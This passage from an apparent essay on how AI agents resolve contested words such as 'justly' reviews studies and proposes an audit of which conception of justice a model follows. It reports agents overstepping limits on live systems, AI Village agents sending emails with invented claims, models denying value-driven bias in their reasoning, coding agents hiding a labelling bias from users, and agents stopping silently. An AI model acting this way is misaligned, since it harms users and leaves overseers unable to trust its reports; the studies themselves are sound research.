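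The agents may have drawn the replacement meaning from their training. When information was missing, a larger share of the words in their search queries appeared nowhere in the user's question, the earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues think these words came from training, and one would expect a default conception to enter a task the same way. However, some of the words may just be synonyms for ones that did appear.

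In three of four comparisons, runs that stated an assumption lost more answer quality than runs that showed no recognition of the ambiguity. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mention an ambiguity mainly when it is severe, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also don't measure a benefit to the reader, who can correct a stated assumption.

### Agents that act on real systems

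An agent with access to live systems can do more harm by misreading a request than a research agent, which would waste the reader's time. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project or silencing an alert. For each job they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, keeping the simulated environment and the correct action the same. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems.

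They ran three models inside three harnesses, with no human approving individual actions. In the table, "overstepped" means the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. The figures are percentages of all runs, and some runs fit none of the columns.

| Harness and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked | Refused or stopped without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
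| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 12.6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 28.2 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Ji and colleagues summarise the danger with a higher figure, which is based only on the runs in which the agent acted. Of those runs, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent crossed a boundary. They recorded whether an agent asked or acted, but not whether an agent that acted had stated an assumption, so we can't tell from their results how openly the agents guessed.

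Claude Haiku asked far more often than the research agents did, and DeepSeek almost never asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex, its developer's harness, but in only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question. They did not test this by adding or removing such a tool within one harness, and the two harnesses may differ in other ways.

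Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness, but it overstepped in about 32 per cent of runs in both harnesses. In Codex, it also took fewer correct actions and stopped silently less often. If the conjecture is right, giving a hesitant agent a way to ask may make it more useful without keeping it from acting on wrong guesses.

The agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain, but vague intentions had a less regular effect. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30 per cent of runs when the intention was clearest, 63 per cent at the third of four levels of vagueness and 50 per cent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is missing, the agent can see several branches and ask which one the user wants, but a vague intention gives it no such list.

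The word "justly" could fit either case. An agent that has already drawn up the four surplus plans can ask the official to pick one, which is similar to asking about a target. If the agent has only her instruction, it would first have to come up with the rival meanings itself. If the pattern carries over, agents would ask more often in the first situation, though perhaps only after discarding the plans that rank low under their default conception of justice.

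Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have reached shared systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5 per cent). So the official should not count on an agent to stop and ask merely because it can't get the payments back. The models in this experiment were mostly small, though, and larger models may be more careful.

### Ambiguity collapse

Both Wen et al. and Ji et al. could score their agents because each task had an intended answer. A contested word may not have one, even in the mind of the person who used it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people usually deliberate and argue about its meaning. The definition excludes words like "bank", which have one correct sense in a given sentence.

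In one example from 2023, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to check its catalogue instead of having people review each book. Librarians, parents and teachers might have disagreed about which books the law covered, but the model's answers left them nothing to discuss.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the risks into three levels:

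- **Process:** people lose chances to deliberate, to develop their own judgement and to take part in shaping the term.
- **Output:** the answer leaves out reasonable alternatives, or rests on the model's reasons in place of the user's.
- **Ecosystem:** one interpretation spreads through many uses until it crowds out the others or breaks an agreement that depended on the word staying open.

Members of a regional council might all vote to spend a surplus "justly" because the word is vague enough for some to read it as helping those in need and others as fairness to taxpayers. An agent that pays out the money effectively chooses one meaning. This ends the agreement, and the members who lose never had a chance to defend their reading in a debate.

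One of the output-level risks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe is "normative smuggling", where the model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral or inevitable. Their example is hiring tools that turn an employer's broad description of a good candidate into a ranked shortlist with scores. The scores look like measurements, but they depend on somebody's view of what makes a candidate good. The surplus agent would do the same if it wrote "the just allocation is targeted aid". If it wrote "I took 'justly' to mean doing the most for the poorest", it would still settle on one meaning, but it would not hide the choice.

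Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle on meanings all the time. They think models differ because so many people ask the same few systems, and because users tend to treat a polished reply as final. Institutions usually settle meanings through recognisable procedures. A court, for example, gives reasons under its judges' names, and a losing party can appeal.

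This compares models with institutions at their best. Caseworkers decide every day who is "in need" without stating a theory of need, and many people they turn down never appeal. Still, an applicant can find out which office refused her and demand a reason, while a model's reading of "justly" that came from training has no identifiable author.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and are concerned only when the choice leads to one of the harms they list. The surplus agent has to choose too, and whether it ought to consult the official first is a separate question. The paper's argument is conceptual. Its examples show that collapse can happen, but not how often it happens or causes harm.

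### Whose view fills the gap

If an agent fills a gap with its own criteria, its decisions on behalf of others should drift towards its default positions. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues found this drift in simulated votes in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025). The two roles in the title come from political theory. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee uses personal judgement about what is good for them, as Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would.

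Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented Americans, and then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote for them on policy proposals. In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no". One version used scores from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and combined them like this:

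U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. The vote goes to the option with the higher total. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Suppose a "yes" scores 40, 45, 50, 60, 65 and 70 over the six periods, and a "no" scores 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 40. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 330 to 290. With the same scores and α at 0.5, "no" wins by about 109 to 89.

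The researchers also recorded each model's default position by asking it about the same proposals without any voter. On contested issues such as immigration, housing and the minimum wage, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83 per cent when it acted as a trustee that gave heavy weight to the long term. For Claude Sonnet the figure rose from 57 to 72 per cent, and it also rose for the two smaller models. The next table breaks down these percentages by voter to show which voters accounted for the change.

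| Voters | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 19 | 62 |
| Independents | 78 | 81 |
| Democrats | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

The models' defaults were mostly liberal, so Republicans had the furthest to move. The drift differed between models. On whether employers and universities may consider race and gender, Claude Haiku's agreement with its own default fell from 57 to 26 per cent when it acted as a trustee, while GPT-4o's rose from 63 to 89 per cent.

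Fulay and colleagues call the drift a bias towards the model's own views, but the drift could come partly from the model's beliefs about consequences. A model that expects universal healthcare to leave nearly everyone better off would use that forecast both to support the policy by default and to predict that a Republican voter would gain from it. The Republican might accept the forecast and still object that the policy takes too much from taxpayers, and an estimate of personal welfare leaves that objection out.

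On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, models generally voted closer to the experts' position when acting as trustees. Every model's default already matched that position, so any drift towards the default would look like an improvement on these questions.

Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether a model predicted their votes correctly or judged their interests well. The models also only voted and had no money to spend. But an instruction to spend a surplus justly is closer to the trustee condition than to the delegate one, because the agent must judge what is right rather than predict what residents would choose. If the result carries over, an agent with that instruction would depart furthest from the wishes of the people who disagree with its model.

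### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

None of the experiments described so far gives an agent the goal of justice or liberation and then records which conception its actions follow. The AI Village, a public project by AI Digest, is a rough substitute. Its agents each have a computer and internet access, share a group chat, and pursue open-ended goals for days or weeks.

For the first goal, in April 2025, four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could for it. Binksmith reports in *Introducing the AI Village* that they searched the web and one of them made a comparison spreadsheet before they chose Helen Keller International. They later added the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised $1,481 for the first charity and $503 for the second.

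"Charity" covers opera houses, food banks and animal shelters as well as global health, so this choice needed some criterion. The campaign's final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, described the two charities as highly effective and recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. That fits a utilitarian reading of doing good, but it also fits maximin or sufficiency, since vitamin A and malaria medicine go mostly to very poor children.

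The appeal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers care about cost-effectiveness, so the agents may have chosen a justification to suit those readers. People could also talk to the agents in the group chat while the agents pursued this goal, and may have influenced what they did.

AI Digest (2026) set almost the same goal a year later, but the organisers recommended a widely known charity. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders, and the stated reason was again impact. In a forum post, one of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called the charity's work one of the highest-impact uses of donations. Because the organisers' advice narrowed the choice, the second run is weak evidence that the agents would favour global health on their own.

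The goal for late October 2025 was closer to a political one. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that the organisers gave the agents the title sentence as their goal, without defining poverty or what would count as reducing it. The agents proposed a research phase and made a spreadsheet of benefit programmes, including food assistance in the United States, Bolsa Família in Brazil and a health insurance scheme in India. They used the spreadsheet to build a screener, a website that tells people which benefits they may qualify for. When they could not promote it on Reddit, they emailed more than 50 charities and other organisations about it.

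These actions imply a reading of both "reduce" and "poverty". The screener counts people as poor if they meet a programme's eligibility rules, so the agents in effect adopted several governments' definitions of poverty. They treated "reduce" as helping people claim support that already exists. Someone who thinks of poverty as a matter of power or unequal shares would have looked for ways to change those programmes, or the tax and property laws around them.

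"Reduce" could mean lowering the number of poor people or lowering the total amount by which they fall short of the poverty line, a distinction familiar to economists. Suppose $1,000 could go either to ten people who are each $100 below the line or to one person who is $1,000 below it. Both uses cut the total shortfall by $1,000, but the first lifts ten people out of poverty and the second lifts only one. We can't tell from the screener which aim the agents had, because it helps anyone who uses it. The screener does seem inconsistent with the reasoning in the charity campaigns, since an agent looking for the most good per hour of work, or for the worst-off people in the world, would be unlikely to have started with a list that included American benefits.

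AI Digest's account records no discussion of what "poverty" meant. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, thought about "leverage points", which concern how to reach a goal rather than what the goal is. The same model later wrote the account, which is mostly about broken links and failed deployments, and could easily have left out a short exchange about definitions. The agents settled on a reading of the word, but it is uncertain whether they noticed doing so.

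The agents' tools may explain the choice better than any conception of poverty. Agents that can write software and send emails, but have no money to give away, will probably produce a website and some emails whatever they think poverty is. The outcome also doesn't show what they would have done if more of their efforts had worked. Google Docs links failed, Reddit blocked them, and they spent the last day failing to correct two missing spaces in a settings file. The only substantive reply they got from an organisation was a polite refusal.

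Tekofsky's later review, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the project an existence proof and not a controlled experiment. There is only one copy of each model, with memories of its earlier goals, and the agents influence one another. Anyone can watch them on the project's website, and an agent that expects an audience may choose a goal that looks good to viewers. The review also found that Claude models tried to send about 300 emails for this goal and a later one. Most of the emails contained invented claims about partnerships or users, so an agent's description of its own work for the poor is weak evidence of what it did.

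### Whether the work changes the agent's politics

What has already happened in an agent's session might affect how it reads an undefined goal. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes an experiment he ran with Jeremy Nguyen and Andrew Hall on whether working conditions change the political attitudes agents express. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played "Worker C", a member of a four-person team, and summarised a technical document.

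The researchers varied four conditions. A manager either accepted the work quickly or rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The manager was either respectful or curt. Pay was either equal or unequal, with the difference based on performance, a coin toss or favouritism towards a system operated by humans. Some agents learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced. Afterwards, each agent rated political statements from 1 to 7.

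Repeated rejection made all three models more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, with the largest effect on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. It also made Claude more supportive of redistribution and trade unions. The average shifts were small, roughly a tenth to a third of a point, but Imas stresses that Claude's shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. A shift of a fraction of a point can be large in standard deviations if a model's answers hardly vary between sessions.

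The agents' pay made little difference to their answers, even when a coin toss decided it. That is surprising if the answers express a conception of justice, because unequal pay for equal work is the condition that most directly raises a question of distribution. Imas suggests instead that the model takes on the character of a worker doing grinding work, as its training text describes such workers.

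The shift could also outlast the session. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. New agents that read notes from the rejected workers expressed more radical views on average, even though their own work went smoothly. The notes mostly described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a check for political content would probably have found nothing to remove.

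ThePrint described the results as pending publication, and Imas says some agents wrote as if they knew they were in a study. The experiment also measured only stated attitudes, and Barmettler's work on Swiss referendums suggests that these may not predict choices. Imas and his colleagues plan to study whether the shift in attitudes affects what agents do. If it does, two copies of the same model could divide the same surplus differently because a manager had repeatedly sent back one copy's forms earlier that day.

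## How to find out which conception a model is using

An official who plans to let an agent spend a surplus can first test the agent's model on invented surpluses. No published study appears to have carried out a complete audit of this kind for justice or freedom, but existing experiments show how to do most of it. The audit has seven steps:

1. List the conceptions that the model might be following.
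2. Write discriminating cases, which are choices where those conceptions recommend different options.
3. Run the cases without defining the contested word.
4. Vary the wording, the language, the names of groups and the deployment context.
5. Repeat the cases as tasks for an agent to carry out.
6. Compare the conception the model states with the one its choices fit.
7. Report how often the choices fit each conception, and how often they fit none of them.

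### Finding the words to test

An agent's standing instructions can be several pages long, so the auditor first has to find the words that allow more than one reading. A method that He, Nadeem and colleagues used in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could help. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training its Claude models, and rephrased them as rules. Five open-weight models then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, they failed to agree in more than 85 per cent.

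A conversation counts as lacking consensus if even one judge dissents, so careless judging alone would produce high figures. If each judge independently gave the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time, the panel would split on about 41 per cent of conversations even under a perfectly clear rule. But each judge would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time to produce the 85 per cent found for equality, so that result is hard to dismiss as noise.

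But the judges may have disagreed about how to treat replies that have nothing to do with equality, rather than about what equality is. Most conversations with a chatbot presumably have little to do with it. A reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula doesn't recognise any right, so a literal judge would fail it, while another judge would pass it because it violates nothing. Another experiment by He and colleagues supports this explanation. They had one model apply rules under 12 reading strategies borrowed from legal interpretation, and measured the disagreement between its verdicts on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). Disagreement averaged 0.317 for a rule that replies must respect freedom of thought, expression and religion. It fell to 0.051 when they changed the rule to forbid content that violates those freedoms.

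The new rule contains the same undefined words as the old one. Someone who thinks only governments can violate freedom of expression would still disagree about the new rule with someone who thinks employers can too, but few ordinary conversations would reveal this. So disagreement on a panel is a good reason to test a word, but agreement does not show that the word is uncontested. Five models might all favour targeted aid because they learned from similar text, and the panel does not include the taxpayers who want a refund.

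### Cases that separate the conceptions

In the original surplus case, targeted aid gave the poor, middle and rich groups $20,000, $31,000 and $65,000, which made it the best plan by both maximin and the sum of logarithms. Suppose it instead gave them $21,000, $26,000 and $50,000, and the other three plans stayed the same.

| Plan | Poor | Middle | Rich | Total | Sum of logarithms | Gap between rich and poor |
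| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 12 | 36 | 90 | 138 | 10.57 | 78 |
| Targeted aid, revised | 21 | 26 | 50 | 97 | 10.21 | 29 |
| Refund | 10 | 33 | 92 | 135 | 10.32 | 82 |
| Levelling | 19 | 28 | 40 | 87 | 9.97 | 21 |

Targeted aid is still the best plan by maximin, because the poor have $21,000 under it and at most $19,000 under any other plan. By the sum of logarithms, growth is now the best plan and targeted aid has dropped to third. A utilitarian and a follower of maximin, who chose the same plan with the original figures, now choose differently.

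The revised case also fails to separate two rules, because a utilitarian who uses logarithms and one who simply adds up income now both put growth first. The original case separates those two, so an auditor who runs both cases gets a different pair of choices from each of five rules.

| Rule | Original case | Revised case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Targeted aid | Targeted aid |
| Utilitarian, using logarithms | Targeted aid | Growth |
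| Utilitarian, using income | Growth | Growth |
| Equality of outcome | Levelling | Levelling |
| Entitlement | Refund | Refund |

This list is still too short. A follower of sufficiency who thinks $20,000 is enough would choose targeted aid both times, as a follower of maximin would, because no other plan gets everyone to that level. A further case could separate them by offering a choice between a plan with incomes of $24,000, $26,000 and $40,000 and one with incomes of $21,000, $40,000 and $80,000. A follower of maximin would pick the first plan. A follower of sufficiency would have no reason to prefer it, since both plans give everyone enough. Testing for desert would require cases that also describe who worked for what.

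A model could also choose targeted aid out of a habit of favouring cash for poor households, without comparing incomes. Suppose business grants would leave the three groups with incomes of 23, 27 and 60, and cash payments would leave them with 20, 36 and 62. A model that follows maximin would choose the grants, even though they sound like the right-wing option, because the lowest income is then 23 rather than 20. A model with the habit would choose the cash.

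The candidates should therefore include rules unrelated to justice, such as choosing the first plan listed, leaving the money in the bank or doing what the official seems to want. An audit of freedom could start with the cases of the servant, the traveller and the saver, which already distinguish three of the four main conceptions.

### How much a few choices show

Suppose the auditor offers a model only growth and the revised version of targeted aid, and then four more pairs of plans with different figures and settings. In each pair, maximin favours one plan and the utilitarian rule with logarithms favours the other. Assume that a model following either rule makes the choice its rule recommends 80 per cent of the time. The model picks the maximin option in four of the five pairs. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this result is under the two rules:

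(0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 4³ = 64

The result is 64 times as likely if the model follows maximin as if it follows the utilitarian rule. An auditor who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 98 per cent confident that the model follows maximin.

That confidence depends on considering only two candidates. A model choosing at random would pick the maximin option in exactly four of five pairs about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for a model following maximin. The result therefore favours maximin over chance by only 2.6 to 1. If the auditor had included chance as a third, equally likely candidate, the probability of maximin would be 72 per cent. Sixteen maximin choices out of 20 would favour maximin over chance by 47 to 1.

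Running more pairs does not help the auditor distinguish between conceptions that predict the same choices. Targeted aid, the maximin option, also leaves a much smaller gap between rich and poor than growth does, so equality favors it too. If the maximin option has the much smaller gap in every pair, the likelihood ratio between maximin and equality stays at 1. An audit can only compare the conceptions on its list, and only by using cases where they predict different choices.

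The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, which they are not if the auditor has only reworded one case. If the model rejects growth because the plan pays for new roads, for example, it will reject growth in every wording, and each rejection will look like evidence for maximin. If wording never affected the model's choice, five maximin choices in rewordings of one case would give a ratio of only 4 to 1. Five such choices in five different cases would give 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

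In practice, answers to rewordings of a case are partly correlated. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent answers that such a set is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of wordings per case and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. Ten cases in 20 wordings each produce 200 answers. If ρ is 0.5, those answers give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Rewordings are still needed to measure how much wording matters, but an auditor who wants to identify a conception learns more from writing new cases than from rewording existing ones.

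### Running the cases

The main runs leave "justly" undefined to find the model's default conception. The auditor also needs comparison runs in which the prompt states which conception to apply. Without them, a model that cannot carry out a rule would look like one that rejects it, as may have happened when GPT-4o rarely found equal divisions.

Comparison runs also provide a measured rate to replace the assumed 80 per cent. If a model told to follow each rule does so 95 per cent of the time, four maximin choices in five give a ratio of 6,859 to 1. At 60 per cent, the ratio is 3.4 to 1. The measured rate may be too high, since a model could follow an explicit rule more reliably than one it adopts by default.

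He et al. tested whether models read rules broadly or narrowly by default. They ran each model with an instruction to read a rule broadly, with one to read it narrowly, and with neither. They kept only the conversations in which the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model reached without instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall. The broad reading dominated completely for a rule about supporting life, liberty and personal security, but most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. An auditor could run the same test with one instruction to follow maximin and another to follow utilitarianism.

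How the auditor describes a conception can also affect the model's behavior. *Navigating the digital spectrum* compares the same models with no persona and with five political personas, each given both as a short label and as a description of several sentences. If a model behaves differently when told to "follow Nozick" than when given a paragraph on acquisition and exchange, the label alone was a poor control.

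The auditor then varies four features that should not affect how a model applies a principle: vocabulary, language, group names and deployment context. Earlier tests showed that loaded vocabulary can reverse some models' positions. Using Neuman's invented groups would show whether a model responds to a group's circumstances or its name. The deployment context includes the operator's standing instructions, any emails that reveal the official's politics and what has already happened in the session. With two vocabularies, three languages, two sets of group names and two contexts, each case has 24 versions. Running all of them lets the auditor estimate the effect of each feature separately.

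The agent version of a case replaces the table with simulated accounts, household records and a payment system. The auditor scores where the money goes, even if the agent reports something different, and records whether the agent asked what "justly" meant. Each plan should take about the same amount of work, so that the agent has no reason to choose one for convenience. The auditor should supply the income forecasts in some runs and let the agent make its own in others, because the agent's values could affect its forecasts as well as its choice of plan.

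### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking the model what it means by justice would be quicker, and the answer is worth recording, but Betley and colleagues found that models' values can bias their answers while the models deny it in their written reasoning. In the main experiment, models estimated quantities that nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet with a friend: if the estimate exceeded a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version of the prompt swapped the two causes.

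The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt did not mention a bet. A model that ignored the bet would therefore land on the good side about half the time, and the researchers defined bias as the departure from that:

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 90 per cent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16, or 58 per cent. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the companies, because the researchers developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models. A model may also score low because it has weaker preferences about the outcome, even if its values influence its estimates.

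Another model sorted the reasoning by whether it admitted bias, mentioned bias as a possibility, denied bias or didn't discuss it. Nobody can tell whether a particular estimate was biased, because the model might have reached it anyway. Betley and colleagues instead calculated the smallest share of biased estimates that must have come with a denial. Suppose that 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side, which implies that 80 are biased. If the reasoning denies bias for 30 of those 90, the other 60 can account for at most 60 of the biased estimates, so at least 20 biased estimates must have come with a denial.

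By this measure, a large share of the bias in Claude models came with denials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 often admitted aiming for the good cause. In one example, donations went to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 called 48 million its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed, but then revised it to 41 million and finally to 36 million. The researchers could read only summaries of most closed models' reasoning. When they examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, they found almost no acknowledgment of the bet's influence.

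Some of the bias may come from a tendency to please the user, who had told the model which outcome was good. Claude models were less biased, though still biased, when the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. A false denial is not necessarily a lie, since a model may have no way of knowing what influenced its estimate. Either way, an auditor can't rely on the model's account of its own reasons.

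An agent could settle on a definition of justice after seeing which plan that definition would favour. GPT-5.5 did something similar when it had to choose at random between two leisure activities. The correlation between its stated preferences and its choices was 0.82. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of randomness, because it often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. With a coin-flipping tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. The auditor can check whether an agent chooses its definition of justice this way by asking for the definition before the agent sees the figures in some runs, afterwards in others, and not at all in the rest.

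A further experiment shows that an instruction to be fair can work on one agent and not on another. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to judge, all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Claude Code and Codex both favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and never mentioned this in their reports to the user. An instruction to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Naming the exact columns to load removed it in both.

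The swapped causes in the giraffe experiment suggest a way to test an agent's forecasts. The auditor could ask twice how much a road programme would raise output, changing only whether a high forecast would lead to a plan that helps the poor or one that helps the rich. If the forecasts differ, the agent's values are affecting its figures. The test should look like ordinary work, because adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average in the giraffe experiment.

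### Reporting the result

With four plans in each of two cases, a model can make 16 different pairs of choices, and the five rules in the table account for only five of them. A model that chooses the refund in the original case and levelling in the revised one fits none of the rules. The report should say so, because assigning every result to the nearest conception would make any model appear to have one.

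Some results will fit a rule by accident. A model that chose at random would match one of the five pairs 31 per cent of the time. With four cases there are 256 possible sets of choices, and a random model would match one of five distinct predictions only about 2 per cent of the time. Slips can also make a model miss the predictions of a rule it usually follows. A model that follows maximin 80 per cent of the time will match both of its predicted choices in only 64 per cent of pairs. A large "none of these" category therefore doesn't prove that the model has some unknown conception.

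The next table shows what part of a report might look like, with invented percentages for one model.

| Setting | Maximin | Utilitarian, logarithms | Utilitarian, income | Equality | Entitlement | None of these | Asked or refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question in a chat | 58 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Agent with accounts | 30 | 10 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

If the auditor averaged the rows, maximin would have 44 per cent, nearly three times the share of any other category, and the auditor might report it as the model's default. The official needs the second row, where maximin is only slightly ahead of maximising income. The report should also separate the kinds of goods involved, because a model that consistently followed Miller's contextualism would look inconsistent in a combined table.

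### Looking inside the model

Developers, and anyone with an open-weight model, can also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as the author's political party, from those numbers. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) reports that similar political perspectives lie close together in a model's activations, so that a straight line can represent the range from liberal to conservative.

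Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the United States Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe at a middle layer scored the Republican's tweet as more Republican about 94 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right for 64.4 per cent of the tweets. The two measures aren't directly comparable, partly because many tweets had no political content, but the activations seem to contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

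A probe detects whatever distinguishes the labels in its training data. Tam's labels were parties, and he or she acknowledges that a direction separating the parties' tweets may not match other ideas of political leaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025) uses labels closer to moral outlooks, the "strict father" and "nurturing parent" frames, which are two ideals of the family that people may also apply to the nation. Using only 117 texts, Asghari and Nenno found single dimensions in a model's activations that correlated strongly with the presence of these frames. But someone who thinks a government should care for people as a nurturing parent would could believe in maximin, sufficiency or equality, so this label does not identify a conception of justice either.

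Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up separate concepts, so they use several dimensions. But no published probe appears to separate rival conceptions of justice.

Researchers can also alter activations to find out whether behaviour changes. The usual method, called steering, adds a direction to the activations at one or more layers while the model is writing:

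h′ = h + αu

Here h is the original activation, u is the direction the researchers found, and α sets how strongly they steer along it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that steering a quarter of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) in Llama 3.1 8B moved the model's Political Compass scores the intended way across 11 wordings. In languages other than English, the altered model gave more unusable answers.

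Tam steered the same model as it completed 150 political sentences. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system. When steered right, it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers in a quotation attributed to a named congressman, which Tam could not trace. Steering did not change some opinions. For example, the completions opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions but cited different authorities.

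Steering can thus change behaviour, but it does not prove that the model normally relies on the direction. Removing the direction is a better test, though Tam's experiment gave uneven results. After the partisan direction was removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it called Medicare for All a step back for patients and still gave a left-leaning answer about repealing Obamacare. Other parts of the model may have carried the same information, or the lean may never have depended on that one direction.

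A probe's readings may also change when the model takes on a role. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three kinds of probe to recognise morally acceptable actions, using uncontroversial examples and no persona. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to disputed issues such as abortion and gun ownership. For actions that conservatives usually defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 per cent with the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 per cent with the conservative one. The probes stayed about as accurate on uncontroversial actions, so testing them only on those would not have revealed the shift.

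One of those probes combined the model's representations of words such as "moral", "good", "just" and "fair". It seems to detect whether the persona approves of an action, but not which conception of justice the approval is based on. An agent's instructions often give it a role too, so an auditor would have to validate any probe under the same instructions the agent will be given.

A probe for conceptions of justice would need training examples in which followers of different principles make different choices but have the same political lean. Steering the model along the probe's direction could then test the probe on cases that distinguish the principles. Suppose a model's choices fit the utilitarian rule with logarithms. Steering it towards maximin should change its choice in the revised surplus case from growth to targeted aid, but should not change its choice of targeted aid in the original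 case. It should also make the model switch from cash payments to business grants when the grants leave the poor with $23,000 and the payments leave them with $20,000. If the model still chose the cash, the direction would more likely represent a political lean or a habit of favouring aid than maximin.

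## Who should settle the meaning, and how

An audit might show the official that her agent follows maximin, but not whether it should, or who has the authority to change that. A model may know more than the official about theories of justice, but that knowledge gives it no right to spend a region's money according to the theory it follows.

### The official, her government and the law

The agent's simplest remedy is to ask the official what she means. It could show her the four surplus plans and explain which conception of justice favours each. If she already had one of those conceptions in mind, a single question prevents a misreading. If not, it leaves the decision with someone whom others can hold responsible for it.

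But the official may not have the authority to decide what the word means. If the council chose "justly" as a compromise, her answer would replace that compromise with her own view. So the agent should also ask who chose the word and who may narrow it. The official may be allowed to narrow it, since councils often deliberately leave such details to their staff. The agent's list of options can also limit her answer, because an official who sees only growth and targeted aid can't choose the refund.

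Her government could instead define the word in the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, which give the most authority to the company's fixed rules, then to the instructions of whoever builds an application on the model, then to the user's. A government that built its own application could therefore make every official's agent use the same conception, so that a household's payment would not depend on which official typed the request.

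People may not know that such an instruction exists. In one example in the Spec, a developer has told the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may be unaware of this. A government can address this objection by publishing its definition, which would also give its opponents something specific to vote against.

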